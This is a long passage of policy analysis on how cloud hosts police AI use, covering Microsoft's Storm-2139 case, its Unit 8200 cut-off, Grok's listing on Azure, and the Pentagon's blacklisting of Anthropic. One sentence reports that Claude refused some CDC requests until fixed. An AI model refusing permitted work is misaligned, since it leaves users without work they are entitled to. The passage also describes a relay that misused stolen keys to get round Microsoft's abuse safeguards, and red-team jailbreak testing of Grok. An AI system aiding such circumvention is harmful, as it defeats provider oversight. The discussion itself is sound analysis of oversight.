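Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a public list of the Digital Crimes Unit's major operations, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. That is Microsoft's own assessment, and the complaint gives a reason for caution. One defendant had a version of the relay designed for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and two others had versions that worked with several companies' AI services. Cancelling Azure keys did not stop these versions from using other companies' services. The relay also saved its images to a machine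 on AWS, so Microsoft, Google and Amazon could each stop only part of the operation.

### What Microsoft knew about Unit 8200

The second case began with a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, which the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources told them that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several also said that the archive had saved Israeli lives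 by helping to prevent attacks.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021. The reporters' sources said he backed a plan for a separate, customised area within Azure. By early 2022, according to an internal document, Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the unit. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The unit told Microsoft it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material.

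These documents establish that the relationship was close and valuable, but they are less conclusive about whether Microsoft knew what the files contained. The strongest claim comes from a passage in the Guardian's version, which Hasnain quotes in *‘A million calls an hour’*. It says that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence such as audio files, and that some staff in Israel appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. It said that the relationship concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. Both accounts could be partly true if engineers and local managers knew but did not tell headquarters.

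By then Microsoft had already completed one review, prompted by employees' concerns and press reports, for which it hired an outside firm that it did not name, according to Fortune. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own machines in the Netherlands, so that limit does not explain what the review missed.

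### A review without opening the files

On 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company ruled out opening the files to check for violations. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

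The reviewers worked instead from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, and an email between engineers may reveal what kind, but they can't show whose voices are on the recordings or what officers did with them. Microsoft's findings therefore neither confirm nor refute the reports about airstrikes.

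The findings undercut the Israeli military's denial. After the investigation appeared, a military spokesperson said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's billing records unless "working with" excludes renting storage.

Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft treats stored files as private, but Azure OpenAI comes with abuse monitoring by default. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft's systems could therefore scan the prompts and images, and its staff could read whatever the systems flagged. A company that hosts frontier models should have better evidence about its customers than one that hosts files, unless the customer is exempt from monitoring. An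 intelligence agency might well ask for such an exemption.

### What stopped, what stayed and what moved

Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision about a week before Smith announced it to employees on 25 September 2025. It disabled specific subscriptions held by the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith's message did not name the AI services or indicate that the unit had lost access to a frontier model. Microsoft's May statement had mentioned language translation among the AI services it supplied. The case is better evidence of a host's willingness to confront a government than of how it would withdraw a model.

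Most of Microsoft's relationship with Israel appears to have survived. Smith assured employees that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the human rights institute IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* notes that Microsoft's other business there was unaffected. +972 Magazine had reported that dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Amnesty International welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel.

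The Israeli unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. A Guardian story in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation's publication. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so the transfer to AWS remains unconfirmed.

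If it did, the main effect of Microsoft's decision was to move the archive to another host, though the unit would still have lost the customised system it had spent years building and would have had to pay for another. A host that announces an investigation gives the customer time to leave, and in this case press reports had alerted the unit even earlier. Freezing the account on 6 August might have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have been acting against a government on the basis of a newspaper article.

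### What prompted action, and how fast

Microsoft detected the stolen Azure OpenAI access itself, but its action against Unit 8200 began with journalists' reporting. IHRB stresses that neither internal criticism nor whistle-blowing triggered that action. This is right about the formal process but understates the role of insiders. Employees' complaints had helped prompt the May review, which failed, and the journalists' later investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and company sources. The information had existed inside Microsoft for years, but it reached people who would act on it only through a newspaper.

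In July 2025, 60 investors also pressed Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Together they held $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company. That December, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a further assessment of its human rights checks, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

Microsoft sued less than five months after discovering the thefts and named defendants ten weeks later. Its announcement of action against Unit 8200 came 50 days after the Guardian's report, but almost four years after Nadella met the unit's commander. Money may explain some of the difference, since the thieves were stealing from Microsoft and the unit was paying it. Ignorance may also explain some of it, if headquarters really did not know. The available evidence does not show how much each contributed.

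The people accused in the Storm-2139 case could contest the allegations before a judge. Neither side has publicly described a comparable forum for the ministry. Smith wrote only that Microsoft had "reviewed this decision" with it. No law required the cut-off. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The restriction came instead from Microsoft's terms of service, which the company wrote, interpreted and enforced by itself. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes companies like Microsoft as holding "kill switches" over state surveillance, and argues that this new power brings new responsibilities.

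### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

When Microsoft opened the second review, it promised to publish the factual findings. In early May 2026, Amnesty International, the digital rights group EFF and three other organisations were still asking for them. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had dismissed the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary. IHRB adds that senior staff from the subsidiary's governance department also left and that Microsoft placed the business under its French arm.

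Microsoft completed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, almost ten months after it began. A Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) quotes the company as saying that its "factual findings remain the same", meaning those Smith had disclosed in September. Microsoft also promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The National (2026) lists periodic reviews of how Microsoft applies its acceptable use and national security policies, more guidance for staff, and encouragement to report concerns anonymously. Anonymous reporting addresses the failure most directly, provided that managers respond to the reports.

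People outside the company are in a weaker position. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes regular consultation with vulnerable groups or their representatives, which lets them raise concerns. But a Palestinian who suspects that Azure holds a recording of their calls has no contract with Microsoft that would let them demand an answer.

Other hosts have disclosed less about their dealings with Israel. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon asking how they were keeping their human rights promises. After Microsoft's September announcement, EFF reported that neither had given a substantive reply and that Amazon had not acknowledged the letter. The Guardian called Microsoft's decision the first known case of its kind by a US technology company, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. There may be earlier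 cases that were never made public, since a host can end a contract quietly and the customer may prefer it that way.

Famous cases are also a poor guide to routine enforcement. Microsoft's list of disruptions tags several operations as AI abuse, but most involve criminals who used AI for fraud, and only the Storm-2139 entry describes stolen access to a model platform. In one of the others, a Vietnam-based group called Storm-1152 got past automated sign-up checks and created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reports that its action against the group cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

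The list does not give the number of Azure OpenAI customers that Microsoft has warned, suspended or reinstated. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a host suspends few customers because few break the rules or because it seldom checks. A useful count would separate customers who broke the terms from those whose keys were stolen, and suspensions that began with the host's own monitoring from those that began with a tip. It would also need to include the number of customers exempt from monitoring.

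## Grok on Azure: whether a host will restrict or drop a model

Microsoft has also had reason to act against xAI, whose Grok family of models it sells. Elon Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX, his rocket company, has since acquired xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, then SpaceXSI, though cloud platforms still mostly list its models under xAI. The Grok chatbot on Musk's social network, X, caused three public scandals between May 2025 and January 2026. Microsoft delayed one Grok model and attached warnings to several, but it does not appear to have removed any as a sanction.

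### A fast launch and a slow one

Microsoft began selling Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini on 19 May 2025. The week before, the Grok chatbot on X had made unsolicited references to "white genocide" in South Africa. *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval* (Jackson, 2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The episode did not delay the listing. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reported that Nadella had pushed to add the models, which arrived in time for the first day of Microsoft's annual developer conference.

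Microsoft runs Grok on its own machines and bills for it, as it does with OpenAI's models, so it has much more control over Grok than over Claude. At first it used that control lightly. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) described content filtering as optional and said customers could "dial the safety settings up or down".

In July 2025 the chatbot on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI released Grok 4 within days. Microsoft had been preparing to launch it on Azure, but Warren's unnamed sources said the posts alarmed people inside the company. Microsoft staff spent July red teaming Grok 4 (attacking it to find weaknesses), and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for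 a handful of customers. It declined to give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson, so the link between the posts and the delay depends on his sources.

Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes a month of joint work with xAI on "responsible design" and a content filter that was now on by default. But Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4* (2025), which sets out the model's abilities and risks, calls it "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly, and reports lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. The delay produced a filter and a warning, but no published evidence shows that it made the model itself as safe as its competitors.

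The delay also applied only to the new model. The antisemitic posts came before Grok 4's release, so an earlier Grok model probably wrote them. Microsoft was already selling Grok 3 and kept it in the catalogue until the following May. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers more than delaying a launch does, because it breaks software that already works.

### What happened after the image scandal

In early January 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual scenes. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, compared with an average of 79 at five other leading sites. Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure* notes that another group of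 researchers estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including thousands that appeared to depict children. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced any decision about Grok in response, and within weeks it expanded its range of Grok models. On 27 February, Moneypenny (2026) announced on Microsoft's blog, in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, that Grok 4 was now "generally available", the status Microsoft gives to models it considers ready for production, and introduced Grok 4.1 Fast. The post did not mention the scandal, but it warned that Grok 4.1 Fast might be more likely than other models on Azure to produce explicit or harmful content, and it described a safety prompt that customers cannot disable. Microsoft may have added the prompt because of the scandal or because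 of its test results.

Microsoft's warnings became harsher over time. In its model cards for three later releases, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, Microsoft said it had found each model "less safe" than others it had evaluated and sold directly. It had advised Grok 4 customers to use its content filter and safety instructions. For the later models it required both, conceded that they "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and told customers to run their own tests. Microsoft continued to sell the models despite these findings.

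*grok-4.6*, Microsoft's card for a model it added in August 2026, contains no such finding. Nor does Microsoft's launch announcement, which Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models* reproduces. Customers cannot tell from either document whether Grok 4.6 did better in Microsoft's tests or Microsoft stopped publishing the results.

Four Grok models left Azure in a routine retirement on 1 May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini and two versions of Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's retirement schedule lists newer Grok models as replacements, and xAI was about to retire Grok 3 and Grok 4 Fast from its own service, according to a copy of its notice at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

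Other hosts have since joined Microsoft in offering Grok. When Microsoft listed Grok 4 in autumn 2025, the only other sources were xAI itself and Oracle's cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Amazon began offering xAI's models five months after the image scandal (AWS, *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). It added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work, in August (AWS, 2026). The table draws on the hosts' catalogues, including AWS's *xAI* and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.

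| Platform | Grok models on offer |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | 4.6 and 4.3 in preview; 4.20 and 4.1 Fast generally available |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4.7, 4.6 and 4.3 |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | 4.7, 4.6, 4.3 and 4.20 |

### Whether conduct on X should count against the model on Azure

The Grok models in Microsoft's catalogue accept images but produce only text. The images in January came from a generator built into the chatbot on X, which posted them directly to the site. Delisting Grok from Azure would not have prevented any of them, so it would have made sense only as a way to punish or pressure xAI.

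The best argument against dropping Grok is that a host should be responsible only for what it sells. Microsoft can test the model on its own machines, filter the output and suspend customers who misuse it, but it does not control the features xAI builds into X. If misconduct elsewhere were grounds for removal, it is hard to see what limits the rule would have, or whether an owner's politics would count. Removal would also hurt businesses that use Grok to summarise contracts and had nothing to do with the images. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so it could use the rule as a respectable excuse to drop one of OpenAI's rivals.

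The best counterargument is that a developer's conduct on one channel is evidence about what it supplies on another. The same company trains the models, decides how much safety testing is enough and writes the documents Microsoft's customers rely on. In July 2025, Microsoft reportedly examined Grok 4 more closely because of the posts on X, and found real problems. Hosting also gives the developer revenue and respectability, since Microsoft markets the models on its platform as ready for business use.

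The second argument justifies testing a model again and publishing the results, but it does not by itself justify removal. A host should decide whether to delist a model based on what the tests find, or on whether the developer cooperates in fixing the problems. By that standard, Microsoft's reported caution in July 2025 was sound. Oddly, in 2026 Microsoft's own test results gave it better grounds for dropping Grok than the images on X did. Microsoft has not published the score at which it would refuse to sell a model, so outsiders cannot tell how close Grok came to it.

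### App stores and regulators

Apple and Google could act against the product that made the images. In January 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged both companies to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem, Nolan reported. Removal would have stopped new users from installing the apps on their phones, though people could still have used X in a web browser. In October 2026 the developer's website still linked to Grok in both stores. Google now also sells Grok's models through its cloud.

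Regulators dealt with X and xAI directly. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, the British prime minister signalled he was open to banning X, and authorities in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government called this "insulting" to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Later that month xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people, and that it stopped users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026), a Reuters story.

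These changes came within weeks and applied to the product that had caused the harm, which delisting Grok on Azure could not have achieved. No one can separate the regulators' influence from that of the senators, the press and the victims. The results were incomplete, and investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were still open in April. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk in its initial public offering* reports that Musk said in March that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok Imagine, the image tool.

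By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images made with Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. In its IPO prospectus, SpaceX also warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes could limit its ability to distribute products "through certain partners". That wording covers hosts like Microsoft, but it does not show that any partner had threatened to leave, since companies list many remote risks in a prospectus.

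### What a delisting threat is worth

A developer facing removal from one cloud stands to lose roughly:

lost sales = sales through that host × share of customers who do not move to another route

Neither Microsoft nor SpaceX has published Grok's sales on Azure, but list prices show roughly how many customers a given level of sales would require. Grok 4.6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so a customer that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back pays $3,200 a month. Sales of $100 million a year would take about 2,600 such customers. If Microsoft dropped Grok and two-thirds of those customers bought it from another seller, Grok's annual sales would fall by about $33 million, which is small compared with the $530 million that SpaceX set aside for lawsuits.

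The share of customers who could follow Grok to another host has grown. In 2025 Azure and Oracle were the main ways for large companies to get Grok through a cloud they already used. They can now also get it from Amazon and Google. SpaceX has been building its own route through a partner programme that trains outside engineers to install Grok for customers. More than 130 companies took part in the programme's early phase, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). Microsoft's threat was therefore strongest in the summer of 2025, when it reportedly made xAI wait, because the other large clouds had not yet signed up. A threat from all the hosts together would be far stronger, but they are competitors, and an agreement among them to refuse a supplier would invite an antitrust case.

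The host has its own reasons not to carry out the threat. Warren describes Microsoft as keen to host everyone's models, and a gap in the catalogue gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. Amazon has the same ambition. Business Insider's *Amazon Plans to Add SpaceX's Grok Models, Boosting AI Offering* (2026) describes its interest in Grok as part of a race among clouds to offer the broadest range of frontier models. Microsoft may also come to need SpaceX's computing power. SpaceX's AI unit held talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

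Dropping the model would also burden customers who have built on it. Changing a model's name takes one line of code, but the replacement may format its answers differently or write longer, more hedged summaries, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's migration advice. The customer then has to test everything again. After a routine retirement, the replacement is usually a newer model from the same developer, but after a sanction it would have to come from another developer and would probably behave less like the original.

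Delisting a model disrupts customers, which is a good reason to give them time to move but a weak reason never to delist, because they already have to replace models regularly. Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and gives at least 60 days' notice, or 30 for a preview. It reserves the right to give less notice if a model has "compliance or security issues", so it has a written basis for emergency removal.

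Microsoft's rules also contain a milder option. Before retiring a model, Microsoft normally marks it "deprecated", which means existing customers can keep using it but new customers cannot start. Microsoft uses this stage to phase out old models, but it could apply it to a developer that fails safety tests. The developer would lose new business while existing customers' software kept working, and Microsoft could reverse the step once the developer fixed the problem.

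## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the clouds' narrow reading of it

A host can use the threat of lost sales to push a developer towards safer models. But in early 2026 the US government used a similar threat to press Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to forbid defence contractors, including the three big hosts, from doing any business with the company.

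### Two limits on military use

The fullest record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used the model, so it relied on the department to honour them. With the limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

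That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military needs it.

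Amodei refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that needed time six months to do so. About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that, effective immediately, companies doing business with the military could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

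### Two readings of the ban

The formal letters that Anthropic received on 4 March were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They relied on two statutes. The first, 10 USC 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, and from technology bought to go into them. The law addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

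The second statute, 41 USC 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, explains that a designation under this law applies to anything a contractor uses to perform a covered contract.

Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude on Bedrock to check missile code for the Pentagon, design airliner cabins and answer employees' questions about pay. Under Hegseth's post, the company would have to give up Claude for all three, and Amazon, itself a military contractor, would have to stop selling Claude to anyone. On the narrow reading, only the missile work would have to change. Amodei took this view, saying the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts (O'Brien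 and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

The narrow reading is hard to apply to contractors. AWS can block an account that belongs to the Pentagon, but a contractor may use the same account for work on missile code and airliner cabins. AWS would have to inspect the work or rely on the contractor to separate it.

### Why the hosts' answer mattered

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military and distribute Claude. The broad reading would have forced each to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Claude would have disappeared from Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry. Taken literally, Hegseth's words would also have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic, which would have threatened its direct sales.

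This threat was far larger than the loss of the Pentagon as a customer. The department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the government offered no evidence against it.

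Microsoft answered first, six days after Hegseth's post. Its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. Google and Amazon gave similar assurances the next day, according to heise's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, which summarises reporting by CNBC, lists what stayed available:

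| Host | Where it kept Claude | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry | The Defense Department |
| Google | Vertex AI | Defence projects |
| Amazon | Bedrock and GovCloud | Defence projects |

Neither outlet reported what AWS did about defence workloads that already used Claude. AWS kept Claude in GovCloud, where both defence and civilian customers run software, so someone had to separate the permitted uses from the prohibited ones. It is unclear whether AWS did this or left it to its customers.

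Other contractors were more cautious. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner dropped Claude from a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

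Each company's response suited its commercial interests. Lockheed could replace Claude cheaply and had a lot of Pentagon business to protect. The hosts earned money from Claude, and Amazon and Google also owned part of Anthropic. Their financial interest does not make their reading wrong, and the government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity. But Lin noted that the department could have quietly enforced the ban by denying offenders new contracts, so the hosts took a risk.

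No court had ruled on the ban when the hosts gave their assurances. Until Lin blocked the ban on 26 March, customers' access to Claude through the clouds depended on how three companies' lawyers interpreted a government order. According to The Decoder, the hosts gave their assurances through spokespeople and did not issue public statements at the time. A hospital using Claude on Bedrock therefore had little else to rely on.

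### What the industry told the courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Microsoft (2026) filed a brief the next day asking Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the department. It complained that the department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but given contractors no time. Suppliers would have to find every use of Claude in their military products, replace it and confirm that the new versions still met their contracts.

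Microsoft was much less confident about the designation's limits in its brief than in its public assurance. It told Lin that the statutory terms could be read to ban products that "merely use or make available" Anthropic's technology. It did not know whether contractors could use Claude for purposes incidental to their defence work. The earlier assurance concerned sales outside defence, so the two statements are compatible, but customers who had heard only the assurance would have underestimated the uncertainty.

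Microsoft also took a position on Anthropic's limits, arguing that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". Its position on surveillance matches Anthropic's, but its position on weapons is much weaker because it would allow a drone to choose and kill its own targets in a war that people had started. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of deepening ties between the two companies, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome.

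TechNet and the other trade groups warned that any agency might turn a dispute over contract terms into a national security designation. Their members had spent weeks "parsing the meaning of social media posts" to work out whether they had to rebuild their products. The groups argued that some technology companies would decide government work was no longer worth the risk.

### Two courts and two statutes

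Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law. Lin, in California, handled the rest of the case.

On 27 August she ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

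She also doubted that officials believed Anthropic was dangerous. Emil Michael, an under secretary, both negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment, although the department's regulations assign the assessment to its intelligence chief. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos.

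The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation under that law while the case continued, citing an "active military conflict" (the war with Iran). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. It also rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

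The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older statute's narrower definition, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied heavily on Hegseth's and Trump's posts and on complaints in Michael's memo about Anthropic's "hostile" dealings with the press. The posts and complaints are strong evidence that criticism influenced the decision, but the department might still have excluded a supplier that refused the clause without any public criticism.

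| Government action | Reach | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Ruled unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | National security systems and technology bought for them | Ruled unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Claude in the department's systems and in defence contracts | In force |

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The hosts adopted roughly this position in the first week of March.

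A split within the administration over the label became public in early September, after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael responded that the label still applied to the department and the defence industry (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

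On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's mid-November case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as ongoing and records no settlement.

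### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

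This argument is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Anthropic has no special authority to decide whether the law should permit a new kind of surveillance, which is a political question. But whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is partly a technical question, and Anthropic knows the model's failures better than most of its customers do.

The government also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work even when the developer doesn't intend them to.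 In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle was weaker. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this argument because the department needs new versions and Anthropic trains each one. But cloud providers and the department test every new version, and the department decides when to install it. Tests could miss a hidden flaw in any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

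These arguments are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Lin's ruling left it free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. The arguments may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since the department would otherwise still depend on Claude indirectly. They do not justify stopping a hospital from buying Claude through Bedrock.

### Leverage against a developer's safeguards

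Proposals to use hosts as enforcement points usually assume that a government will use them to make AI safer. Here the government threatened Anthropic's access to its hosts because Anthropic would not remove limits that it regarded as safeguards. The government did not need new powers over model platforms to do this, because it was a large customer of the hosts and a threat to that business was enough to put their sales of Claude in doubt.

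Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. It was unusually well placed to resist, because it had other customers worth billions of dollars and its hosts had their own reasons to keep selling Claude. If the same order targeted a smaller developer, hosts might read it broadly because they would lose almost no revenue by dropping the model.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also affect how developers train their models. The majority held that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." If training a model can count as manipulating it to deny a function, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks might qualify as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

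Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. It said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

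## Anthropic's monitoring conditions on other companies' clouds

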